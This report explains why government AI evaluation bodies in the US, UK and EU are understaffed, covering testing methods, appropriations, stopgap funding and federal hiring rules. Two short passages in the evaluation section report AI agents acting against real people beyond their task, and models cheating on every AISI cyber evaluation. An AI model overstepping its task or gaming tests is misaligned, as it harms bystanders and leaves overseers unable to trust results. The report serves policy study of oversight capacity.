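# Why government AI evaluation bodies stay understaffed

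## What government AI evaluation bodies do and how their capacity is measured

A government AI evaluation body is a public organization that tests advanced AI models to find out what they can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests. The United Kingdom and the United States both founded such bodies in 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a joint forum for this work formed in November 2024.

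Several of these bodies have far fewer people and far less money than their tasks require. They lack evaluation capacity, the ability to test new models competently and in time for the results to affect decisions. Every new technical agency goes through a buildout, the period from its creation until it has the capacity its tasks require. Older American agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, have longer records of their buildouts, which help distinguish ordinary delays from signs of a stall.

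### Three bodies and their legal basis

The US center for testing AI models is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page describes as his plan. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center exists by executive decision rather than by statute. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the secretary to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, which would give the work a legal basis.

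The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also has no statutory basis. According to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, the prime minister and the science secretary launched it at a summit in November 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It took its present name in February 2025.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and gets its powers from a statute, the AI Act of 2024. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that the office alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots. The American and British bodies, by contrast, rely on companies' agreement to test closed models.

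### From a new model to a finished evaluation

A government evaluation body first needs access to the model it will test. Some companies publish their model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. Most of the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private, so the government body has to negotiate access.

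*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, testers send questions and see only the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access includes the weights, the architecture, the training data and the development documents. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) asked for a version of each model without the training that makes it refuse, the ability to switch safeguards off, and a way to train the model further. A refusal reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got past it. The US center's agreements go some way towards this kind of access. According to a NIST presentation (March 2026), they cover models before and after release, and companies waive their terms of service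 so that the center's staff may try to break the safeguards.

Companies have reasons to limit outside access to their models. Hurel and colleagues count leaks of intellectual property and exploitation by state-sponsored hackers among its risks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. A testing body therefore needs lawyers who can draft access agreements and security specialists who can convince a company that its unreleased product will not leak. AISI gives every major company and every pre-release test a code name, and only people on a named list may see the material.

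Most of the design work has to happen before the model arrives, because the window for testing is short. AISI writes, reviews and approves its experiments in advance, along with a draft of the final report. The designers start with a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, such as how coding skill could help someone attack a power grid. Detailed risk models often draw on secret information about hostile groups and their methods, so building them can require security clearances and rooms approved for classified material. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the US center's role is to lead unclassified evaluations. To get expertise it lacks, the center chairs a task force whose members include the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health.

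AISI uses four main kinds of test, and the later ones in this list take much more human effort than the first:

- Automated question sets, which a second AI model grades against a marking scheme that subject experts have written.
- Agent tasks, in which the model gets software tools and has to complete a job of many steps, such as finding a hidden piece of text on a target computer.
- Expert red teaming, in which biologists, chemists or hackers spend time with the model and probe it for dangerous help.
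- Uplift studies, which compare people who work with the model against people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

Subject experts supply the content of these tests, and machine-learning engineers turn it into working software. Engineers at the US center built a replica of Google's office programs from scratch and filled it with thousands of realistic files to learn whether attackers could hijack an AI agent that handles office work. AISI estimated that its first test suites took thousands of hours of work. Organizations outside government can do some of this work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry-risk test that Scale AI, a company, published in partnership with the center.

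Staffing needs depend partly on how long tests stay useful. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has estimated what the US center's tasks would cost, expects test suites to run for many years before they need major updates, so engineers could build them early and then move to other work. That looks optimistic. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to watch for saturated tests, on which the strongest models all score too highly to be told apart. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found performance in some areas doubling every eight months. At that pace, evaluation bodies need permanent posts for building tests.

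Part of running the tests is elicitation, the search for the model's best performance. Testers vary the instructions, tools and settings, and they must do this on separate questions from those used for the final score. Otherwise they tune the setup to the scored questions and overstate the model's ability. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the reported result.

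Computing power affects an evaluation's results as well as its speed. In work that AISI published in 2026, raising the usual limits on an agent's computation changed its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. A body that is short of computing power may report that a model is weaker than it is.

AISI's 2024 account gives an idea of the time involved. It sorts tests into tiers and moves to a slower tier when a faster one turns up something worrying:

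| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attack strategies, some expert red teaming | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks |

The institute called these tiers an ideal it was still working towards. It did not settle whether a light test can miss a danger that a slower one would catch.

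Evaluation bodies need dedicated engineers for the test environment. During a cyber evaluation that AISI reported in August 2026, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access and added live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most evaluation work around the start of October.

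Evaluators then have to interpret the score, checking whether the model solved the problem or found the answer online, and whether a failure was due to a faulty question. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. TNW's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the institute says no cheating escaped the manual review behind its published results, though such review may not keep up as models improve. For these reviews, experts read transcripts, sometimes hundreds of pages of them. Statisticians also help interpret scores. NIST used results from 22 models on three common tests to show that better statistical modeling often gives a more precise measure of how uncertain a score is.

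The last step is a report, which may go to the company, to other parts of government or to the public. A company can use it to fix a safeguard before release. Officials can use it to decide whether to buy a system or warn the operators of hospitals and power plants. Many of these reports are confidential, and publication can stop for reasons unrelated to the testers' ability. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed accounts in June that the administration had told the US center to stop publishing reports on leading models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad, since NIST lists assessments of Chinese models and new draft guidance from after June, and the halt seems to apply mainly to American models.

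### Five stages of capacity

IFP describes what the US government needs as a team with "the mandate, access, and technical skill" to answer policymakers' questions. To compare agencies over time it helps to add two things to that list, money at the front and use at the end. This gives five stages:

1. **A mandate.** Someone with authority has told the body to do the work, by statute or by executive decision.
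2. **Money that can be spent.** A budget request or a promise does not count. The White House asked for $27 million for the US center for fiscal year 2027, but the center cannot hire on the strength of a request.
3. **Technical posts filled.** People who can design, run and interpret tests are at work, as opposed to posts that exist on a chart.
4. **Access to models and equipment.** The body can get the models that matter, early enough and deeply enough, and has the computing power and secure facilities to test them.
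5. **Finished evaluations that someone uses.** A company, an official or a buyer has a result in hand in time to act on it.

An agency can reach one stage without reaching the next. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has a mandate to defend critical infrastructure, but according to IFP, it still had no access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, weeks after the model's release. Agencies can also return to an earlier stage, as AISI did for some weeks when it paused its riskiest tests even though its staff and budget were still in place.

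Use is the hardest of the five to observe. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how companies and the institute use test findings to strengthen safeguards, but this is the government's view of its own institute. Counting published reports is easier, but it will understate the work of bodies that report in private. Hurel and colleagues credit AISI with assessing 30 models in two years, which measures its output but not how many decisions the assessments changed.

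### Why total headcount misleads

Newspapers and legislators usually judge an agency by how many people work there. For a testing body this figure can err in either direction.

Headcount overstates testing capacity when it includes staff who don't test models. The EU AI Office, for example, supervises models but also employs lawyers and policy officers to write guidelines and codes of practice. Such staff are necessary, since access agreements require lawyers, but they cannot test a model. IFP's cost estimate assumes six to ten technical employees for each person in support, so a body of 70 would have 60 or more technical staff. A regulator of the same size in which half the staff were lawyers and policy officers would have 35. Agencies also publish different figures. AISI (2024) announced a team of "over 30 technical researchers" in its first year, and the current AISI profile also gives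 a number for technical staff but not for the policy, operations and strategy teams. Comparing such a figure with another agency's total makes the British institute look smaller than it is.

The size of a staffing shortfall depends on the baseline. For example, a hypothetical body has 60 staff, but its founding plan called for 100, its current budget pays for 75, and it employed 80 a year ago. It could accurately report that 40 percent of its posts are vacant, that 20 percent are vacant, or that it has lost a quarter of its staff. Estimates of need also vary with what the body is expected to do. IFP put the US center's funding at about $15 million a year and estimated that a limited version of the center would cost $26 million and a fully equipped one $84 million. That funding is more than half of the first estimate but less than a fifth of the second.

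A headcount can be too low when borrowed people do part of the work. An employee on secondment works for one organization but often stays on the payroll of another. The US government calls this a detail when both organizations are federal agencies. Only some counts include these people. The experts whom other agencies send to the US center's task force may not appear in its staff count, and a contractor's chemists won't either. Budgets count full-time equivalents (FTEs) rather than people, where one FTE is one person's full-time work for a year. Two half-time biologists make one FTE, and an engineer who starts in July counts as only part of one for that year.

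A better measure of capacity is the number of technical staff on a stated date, with borrowed staff listed separately. Technical staff are the people who design, run or interpret tests or maintain the systems the tests run on. If an agency publishes only its total headcount, that total is an upper limit on the number of technical staff it employs directly.

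## How a law becomes money an agency can spend

American agencies need two kinds of law before they can pay a new employee. An authorization creates a program or approves funding for it, often up to a stated sum. An appropriation lets the agency spend money, and the Constitution bars withdrawals from the Treasury without one. A new agency with a detailed mandate and an authorization of $50 million a year can therefore have no money. Agencies usually have to spend an appropriation within one fiscal year, which runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026.

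Separate committees write authorizations and appropriations. In the House, the Science Committee drafts authorizations for NIST, and the Appropriations Committee decides how much NIST gets. Members can vote for a generous authorization without taking money from anything else. Appropriators, however, work within an overall limit, and NIST shares its spending bill with the Justice Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation. A few agencies have other sources of income. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws on the Federal Reserve, and the FDA charges user fees.

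### The budget cycle

Departments start work on a budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year it covers. For fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027, their offices began drafting requests in the spring of 2026. Each department combines and trims these requests, then sends the result to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, around September. OMB usually replies in late November with the amounts the president will support, and agencies get a short time to appeal.

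The president's budget request has no legal force. It is due in early February, although the fiscal 2027 request came out in April 2026. The House and Senate appropriations committees hold hearings and draft 12 bills, each covering a group of agencies. Both chambers have to pass the same text of each bill and the president has to sign it, in principle by October 1.

OMB then apportions the money, dividing it by time period (usually quarters) or by project. One purpose is to make the money last all year, according to *Continuing Resolutions* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An office can use the money to sign a contract or make a job offer only after the department has passed shares down to its bureaus.

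An agency can lose an appropriation even after it becomes law. In October 2026, the president cancelled $810 million of spending that he had signed into law (Kosar, 2026, *Trump cuts $810 million in federal spending he previously approved*).

### What NIST was promised in 2022

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 funded its best-known provision, subsidies to chip factories, but most of its science half only authorized spending. That included about $10 billion for NIST over fiscal years 2023 to 2027, an average of roughly $2 billion a year.

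Appropriations have stayed well below the authorized amounts. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts NIST's total at $1,156.9 million for 2025 and $1,847.1 million for 2026. The 2026 total includes $663.2 million for one-time projects that members of Congress picked. Without those, NIST got $1,183.9 million, about three-fifths of the average authorized sum. The administration then requested $853.9 million for 2027.

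### A small center inside a large account

Congress seldom names a small center in the appropriation itself. NIST has three accounts, which fund research and services, industrial programs, and buildings. The US center's money comes from the research and services account and makes up less than 1 percent of the $1,249.2 million in that account in 2026.

The law sets an account's total, and an explanatory statement accompanying the bill contains instructions for dividing the money. The statement generally lacks the force of law unless the act adopts its terms, but agencies rarely ignore it because the committees that write it will also write next year's bill.

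A small center's budget can depend heavily on the statement's wording. The wording for the US center in 2026 was "up to $10 million", which sets a maximum rather than the minimum that "not less than $10 million" would set. NIST could comply by giving the center $10 million or $4 million, so news reports that a center "received" such a sum may overstate its budget.

The parent agency can also add money. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70 percent of the research account. Agencies can generally move money within an account without a new law, although they often have to notify committees in Congress. A NIST director who wanted a bigger AI center could slow work in another laboratory to pay for it, and one with other priorities could slow the center's work to fund another laboratory. Excluding one-time projects, the account shrank from $857.2 million in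 2025 to $843.9 million in 2026, so extra money for AI testing would have meant less for other research.

### Continuing resolutions

Congress rarely finishes its spending bills on time. It usually passes a continuing resolution instead, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running on roughly last year's terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) counts 207 of them since fiscal 1977, with at least one in 46 of those 49 years. On average, some part of the government spent 118 days of the year on stopgap funding before Congress finished its spending bills.

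The resolution now in force keeps most programs at fiscal 2026 levels until December 11, 2026. It became law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The text in Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A—Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) has three standard provisions that affect a young agency:

- Agencies get money at last year's rate, for as many days as the resolution lasts.
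- They may not start or resume any activity that had no funding last year.
- They may take "only the most limited funding action" needed to keep existing work going.

The first provision prorates last year's funding. October 1 to December 11 is 72 days, or about 20 percent of a year, so a program that had $10 million last year gets about $2 million for that period, even if the president has asked Congress to triple its budget. A program that did not exist last year gets nothing under this formula.

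A one-year-old agency can run short of money without adding anyone. Suppose its first appropriation covered 20 people who started in July. It paid them for three months of that fiscal year, so keeping them for all of the next year costs four times as much. FBI officials described this problem in GAO's *Continuing Resolutions* (2009). Stopgap funding left out the full-year cost of recent hires, as well as annual raises and higher benefit costs, so the bureau covered these costs by leaving existing posts empty.

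The current resolution offers some protection to people already on the payroll. An agency may draw its salary money faster to avoid furloughs (temporary unpaid leave) once it has cut or delayed other administrative costs, but this doesn't help it fill vacancies. Agencies may also be able to start new work with unspent money from earlier years, but a new agency has none.

### Anomalies

Congress can write exceptions, which budget officials call anomalies, into a continuing resolution. GAO counted about 690 of them in fiscal years 2010 to 2022. Roughly half gave a program a specific sum. Another 204 extended an expiring legal authority, and 139 changed how fast a program could spend.

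OMB usually starts asking agencies for proposals in July, before the fiscal year begins. It reviews them and sends a list to Congress, which can drop items or add its own. A small center has to compete for attention at each stage. According to *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026), the list the White House sent in November 2026 ran to 12 pages and included $5 billion for missile defense, $2 billion for the moon program and $70 million for monitoring biological threats and infectious disease.

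The resolution now in force contains Commerce Department anomalies for the 2030 census, weather satellites and broadband, but none for NIST. It also waives the ban on new starts for several nuclear weapons projects, so Congress can make such exceptions, but it has rarely done so for activities that had no money the year before. GAO found about 280 anomalies from fiscal 1999 to 2009, and only a few funded activities like these, such as a presidential transition.

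OMB can make a smaller exception on its own by releasing more than the usual daily share to a program with special needs. A new program moving to its first full year of operation may qualify. This gets money to the program sooner, but only money that Congress has already provided.

### Funding lapses

If a resolution expires and nothing replaces it, agencies that depend on annual appropriations have to stop most of their work. The Antideficiency Act generally forbids officials to commit money before they have it, so they can't make new job offers. The recruiters and security staff who process candidates may be on furlough, and a candidate with another offer may not wait.

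GAO recorded funding lapses of 16 days in fiscal 2014, 2 days in 2018 and 34 days in 2019. The 2019 lapse closed only part of the government, including agencies funded by the same spending bill as NIST. Fiscal 2026 opened with a 43-day lapse that ended on November 12, 2025. The law that ended it funded agencies under nine of the 12 spending bills only until January 30, according to *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Department of Homeland Security had a separate lapse in 2026. If Congress misses the December 11 deadline, agencies will face the third lapse of the calendar year, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026).

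Agencies lose time even when Congress averts a shutdown at the last minute. Health and Human Services officials told GAO that their finance and personnel offices prepare for a shutdown each time a continuing resolution is about to expire. Money available for more than one year is safer, since an agency can keep spending what remains of it during a lapse in appropriations.

### The effect on recruitment

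GAO's most detailed evidence on hiring comes from its 2009 audit of six agencies, including the FBI, the FDA and the Bureau of Prisons. All six had left some posts unfilled during continuing resolutions because they either did not know how many people their final budget would support or needed the money for something more urgent.

Officials at the FDA and at the Administration for Children and Families, which funds social programs, were reluctant even to begin recruiting. They feared that their lists of qualified applicants would expire before they could make offers, or that the final budget would be too small and the work would be wasted. In 2009, the FBI hired on the assumption that Congress would approve the president's request. If Congress had given it less, the bureau would probably have had to suspend hiring for the rest of the year.

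Delayed hiring can affect an agency's work long after the budget passes. New claims processors at the Veterans Benefits Administration needed up to 24 months of training to reach full performance, so hiring them late reduced service in later years. Long stopgaps also distort what agencies buy. Sager (2013) reported in *Budget Issues*, a GAO statement to the Senate, that agencies short of time may spend their money on lower-priority items because they can buy them quickly. In 2006 the veterans' health system committed 60 percent of its budget for one type of building maintenance in September, the last month of the fiscal year.

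More recent audits found similar problems. In GAO's 2022 study, officials at the Agriculture Department's rural development office said they may not make any job offers during a continuing resolution. GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026) found that the Defense Department spent an average of about 123 days a year under continuing resolutions from 2011 to 2025. Managers of the F-35 fighter program estimated that their financial staff spent 20 percent of their time adjusting the budget because of them.

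These audits rely mostly on what officials told GAO, and the officials could not say how much work the hiring delays had cost them. Some agencies managed well. The Veterans Benefits Administration met its hiring goals by the end of each of the four years before the 2009 audit, and the three agencies in the 2022 study kept their services going without major disruption. But all of these were established organizations with staff in place and years of practice with stopgaps. Some of their programs also had steady funding, so last year's rate was close to what they needed. An agency that is still being built up needs much more than that, so the audits probably understate the problem for new agencies.

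### Stopgap money

A center that cannot wait for an appropriation can look for money and people elsewhere in the government. The US center has already borrowed from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal technology. IFP notes that the loan was specifically for developing ways to evaluate AI and manage its risks. The fund's own authority to operate runs only to December 11, 2026, under the same stopgap law that funds the agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

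The Commerce Department also has a reserve, the Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time investments. The department could use it to pay for computers or secure rooms for a testing center, or to help with a temporary surge of work.

The Economy Act lets one federal agency buy services from another, so the Energy Department, for example, could pay NIST to test a model the department wanted to use. The testers then work on the paying agency's priorities, and the income ends when that agency stops ordering tests.

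An agency can borrow employees from other agencies without any transfer of money. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities, state governments and some nonprofits can also lend people. But their home organizations can call them back, and they take what they have learned with them. IFP judges that borrowed staff and payments from other agencies together would not support even its limited version of the US center.

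One-time money is a poor way to pay for permanent posts because salaries recur. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. A single payment of $10 million would cover about 28 such employees for one year or nine for three years. After that, the center would need a regular budget to keep them. Careful managers therefore spend one-time money on equipment, contractors and fixed-term staff.

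The Bureau of Prisons ran into this problem on a much larger scale. In fiscal 2008 it received more than $296 million in supplemental appropriations and transfers from other Justice Department accounts. The continuing resolution for 2009 left that money out of the bureau's standard rate, although the bureau still had the staff and prisoners. Congress had to add an anomaly so the bureau could keep paying its existing employees.

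### An agency created in January 2027

Suppose the president signs a law on January 15, 2027, that creates an AI evaluation agency inside the Commerce Department. The law authorizes $50 million a year but appropriates nothing. Fiscal 2027 is already under way, and Congress finishes that year's spending bills without funding the agency. Meanwhile, Commerce staff prepare the agency's budget papers and job descriptions.

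The department sent its fiscal 2028 request to OMB months before the agency existed, so any money for the agency would have to be added late. This example assumes that the White House agrees to add $20 million, that Congress approves that sum after the average delay, that OMB takes 30 days to apportion it, and that recruits start four months after the agency advertises their jobs.

| Date | What happens |
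|---|---|
| January 15, 2027 | The president signs the law that creates the agency |
| Spring 2027 | The president asks Congress for $20 million for fiscal 2028 |
| October 1, 2027 | Fiscal 2028 begins under a continuing resolution, and the agency gets nothing |
| January 27, 2028 | Congress appropriates the $20 million, 118 days into the year |
| February 26, 2028 | OMB apportions the money |
| March 1, 2028 | The agency advertises its first jobs |
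| Early July 2028 | The first evaluator starts work |

The first evaluator arrives almost 18 months after the signing, and for more than 12 of those months the agency has no money. It then has too little time to spend what it gets, because only three months of the fiscal year remain in July. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year per evaluator, 20 evaluators starting that month would cost $1.75 million by September 30. Unless Congress had made the $20 million available beyond that date, the agency would have to commit the rest to contracts and equipment or lose it.

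The timetable depends mostly on what appropriators do. If Congress added money to the final fiscal 2027 spending bill and passed it at the end of March 2027, the first evaluator could start in early September, less than eight months after the signing. If the money came through an anomaly in the October 2027 continuing resolution instead, the start would move to about March 2028.

Congress could also abandon the regular bills, as it did for fiscal 2025, and extend the resolution through September 2028. Without an exception, the agency would have to wait for the fiscal 2029 budget. With the same delays, its first evaluator would arrive in July 2029, almost two and a half years after the agency was created. Until then, any testing would depend on people and money Commerce could borrow.

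## How the US government hires and pays technical specialists

An agency that has money appropriated by Congress must still hire through the federal system. Most federal civilian jobs belong to the competitive service, which grew out of the Pendleton Act of 1883. Before the act, politicians gave many government jobs to their supporters. The act made agencies compare applicants' qualifications in an open competition. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets the rules, and each agency does its own hiring.

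### A standard hire from start to finish

Under an executive order of October 2025, a committee in each agency has to approve every vacancy before a manager can fill it. After approval, personnel staff write a position description and assign the job a grade, which determines its pay range. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) explains that agencies can often reuse an old job analysis, but a post unlike any other in the agency needs a new one. A new AI testing body will have many such posts.

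The agency announces the job on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment website. Since May 2025, announcements for all but the lowest grades have had to include four essay questions. One asks applicants how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities.

After the deadline, personnel staff remove ineligible applicants and rate the rest. For years they relied mainly on questionnaires in which applicants rated their own skills. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024), 90 percent of competitive announcements open to the public used only such a questionnaire and a résumé review by personnel staff. This screening is a poor way to tell a machine learning expert from someone who overrates themselves. In May 2025 OPM told agencies to stop ranking applicants by self-assessment and to use at least one technical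 or alternative assessment in every competitive hire.

Applicants who reach a minimum score go onto a list of eligible candidates called a certificate. The manager interviews some of them and chooses one. Veterans' preference can restrict this choice by giving eligible veterans priority. Once the candidate accepts a tentative offer, the agency completes its background check and sets a start date.

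Federal hiring took an average of 101 days in fiscal 2024, according to OPM data reported by MeriTalk, and the administration has told agencies to get it below 80. The Federation of American Scientists splits the average into 55 days from the manager's request to the accepted offer and 46 more until the new employee starts. Almost half of the wait comes after the candidate accepts, when a competing employer can still make an offer.

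The average is rough. OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* starts when a manager's request enters the system, so it can miss the weeks an agency spends getting a new post approved. GAO's *DHS Hiring* (2024) found that some parts of the Department of Homeland Security started counting when they announced a job and others when applications arrived. Newhouse (2026), in *The watchdog gets watched*, reported that GAO's inspector general also found missing data and inconsistent starting points in GAO's own hiring figures for fiscal 2024.

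Jobs that involve classified information also require a security clearance, which can add several months to hiring. Other vetting slows hiring too, even for jobs that don't involve classified information. The Department of Homeland Security missed its hiring-time targets for nine of 13 priority occupations in fiscal 2022, and GAO attributed some of the variation between jobs to requirements such as polygraph tests and medical exams. The department can let some recruits start before their background investigations are complete. A testing body could similarly give new staff unclassified work while they wait for a clearance.

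### The General Schedule ceiling

The General Schedule sets pay for most federal professionals, with 15 grades of ten steps each and adjustments for local labor markets. The law caps these salaries at Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees. That level is $197,200 in 2026, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a parallel scale, and the NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026) shows how the cap affects pay in the Dallas area. Grade 15 starts at $160,836 and rises by about $5,400 a step until it reaches the cap at step 8, so steps 9 and 10 bring no increase. Without the cap, the top step would pay about $209,000.

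Leading AI companies commonly advertise base salaries above $300,000 for experienced researchers, plus company shares. The highest General Schedule salary in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, less than two-thirds of that base. The White House's AI and Tech Talent Task Force conceded in *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) that the government "cannot match private sector compensation" for technical roles. IFP used the $195,200 figure as the midpoint for the US center's technical staff, and estimated that the center would have to pay senior researchers and team leads more than the schedule allows.

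For people early in their careers, the gap depends largely on the grade the agency assigns. The U.S. Digital Corps, a federal fellowship for young technologists, hires at grade 9 and starts at $86,000 in Washington. The newer U.S. Tech Force hires at grade 14 and pays $150,000 to $200,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). A person familiar with the program told the outlet that its applicants lack the experience typical of grade 14, and that it was unclear how their pay would affect colleagues' morale.

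### Shares, citizenship, location and job security

The law forbids federal employees to work on government matters that affect their financial interests. A researcher who joins a testing body from an AI company may therefore have to sell shares in that company or stay out of work that affects it. Staying out makes little sense if the job is to test that company's models. Selling can be hard if the shares do not trade publicly, and people who leave a company often forfeit shares that have not yet vested.

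Tech Force has tried to ease this problem for managers who take leave from private companies to work in government. In March 2026, the Justice Department approved a plan that lets them keep their deferred pay packages. Ethics specialists have been uneasy about the plan, and Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026) noted that it was unclear how these managers would avoid conflicts of interest. In AI evaluation the conflict would be severe, since testers could hold a stake in the company whose model they were judging.

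Competitive federal jobs are usually open only to US citizens, which excludes many of the foreign researchers who work at American AI companies. Location also matters, because NIST's main campus is in Maryland and most of the leading AI companies are in the San Francisco area. Commerce officials told GAO that some cybersecurity employees had left the department for jobs closer to home.

Newcomers also have less job security than established civil servants. They serve a probationary or trial period, generally of one or two years. Until 2025, agencies had to consider only performance and conduct when deciding whether to keep them. According to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), an April 2025 executive order let agencies also weigh their own needs and organizational goals. The agency now has to certify, in the last 30 days of the period, that it wants to keep the person. As of June 2026, OPM's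 position was that dismissed probationary employees had no right of appeal until it finished a new rule.

### Ways around the standard rules

Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip rating and ranking and offer the job to any qualified candidate. After President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, OPM granted this authority for AI jobs in six occupations, including computer scientist and data scientist. By April 2024 agencies had used it in about 30 percent of their announcements for AI and related jobs. Direct hire shortens the first half of the process but doesn't speed up the background check or raise the pay ceiling.

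OPM also allowed agencies to hire temporary AI staff through the excepted service, which covers federal jobs outside the standard competitive rules. Agencies could adjust the qualifications and quickly fill posts for terms of up to four years. That limit may suit a researcher who plans to return to a university or company, but the agency then has to replace its specialists when they know the work best.

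Other authorities raise pay. Agencies can create senior scientific posts above grade 15 for leading researchers. Critical pay goes further and is for jobs that require exceptional expertise and are essential to an important mission. OPM has to approve it in consultation with the White House budget office, and the law allows 800 such jobs at a time across the whole government. These are the highest salaries available in 2026:

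| Route | Highest salary |
|---|---|
| General Schedule | $197,200 |
| Commerce Department pay bands | $197,200 |
| Senior scientific post | $209,600, or $228,000 if OPM has certified the agency's appraisal system |
| Critical pay | $253,100, unless the president approves more |

A senior scientific post pays at most $30,800 more than the General Schedule maximum. That is too little to close the pay gap with AI companies, although it may persuade someone who already wants to work in government.

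NIST has its own pay system, which replaces the 15 grades with a few broad bands and gives managers more freedom over starting salaries and raises. In the Commerce Department's *Standard Pay Tables* (2026), for example, one band for Alaska covers grades 13 and 14 and runs from $120,348 to $196,146. A manager can offer a good engineer much more than the minimum without creating a more senior job. But the top band still ends at $197,200, so the system helps most with mid-career staff.

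Universities can lend staff to federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, generally for two years, with a possible extension to four. The university can keep a professor on its payroll and have the agency reimburse it, so the professor need not take a pay cut. AI companies cannot lend people this way because the act does not cover them.

Congress has created further exceptions. The Department of Homeland Security has a separate hiring system for cybersecurity staff, and financial regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set their own pay. Outside the US, the UK AI Security Institute adds technical allowances to civil service salaries, while the EU AI Office has to use the EU's pay grades.

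In fiscal 2024, 26 percent of federal hiring managers did not know about the hiring flexibilities available to them, and 25 percent did not know about the pay incentives, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A small testing center depends on its parent agency's personnel office to know about these options and be willing to use them.

### The AI hiring drive of 2023 and 2024

Biden's October 2023 order started a "National AI Talent Surge" across the government. In the following month, AI applications to federal technology fellowships and similar programs were on average 288 percent higher than in earlier periods. Two of the fellowships received more than 2,500 applications for AI and related jobs in two weeks.

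Hiring was steady but much smaller. By the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people directly and another 22 through the technology programs. The total passed 200 that summer, against a goal of 500 by September 2025, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*. It reached 250 by October 2024, according to Lawfare. At about 20 hires a month, the hiring drive was roughly on schedule.

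The count covered "AI and AI-enabling roles", which included lawyers, program managers and recruiters as well as engineers. Only some of the 250 could have designed or run an AI evaluation. Agencies also reported needing more than 350 specialists beyond the 500 they planned to hire.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the government had carried out all 13 of the order's management and personnel requirements that GAO checked, such as setting up the task force that ran the drive. Meeting these requirements on time is much easier than keeping the people hired.

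### The 2025 freeze and departures

President Trump froze civilian hiring on January 20, 2025. Agencies could not fill vacant posts or create new ones, except in immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. In February he ordered a plan under which agencies would hire no more than one person for every four who left. He extended the freeze twice, the second time to October 15, and then replaced it with the committees that now approve each vacancy.

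Agencies began dismissing probationary employees in February 2025. People who had joined during the AI hiring drive were especially vulnerable to dismissal because most had been in their jobs for less than two years. Bennett (2025), in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, reported in April that most of the more than 200 AI experts had gone. Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who had helped hire about 250 people, estimated that 10 percent, or about 25, remained, according to The Independent. The government has not published a better figure than her estimate.

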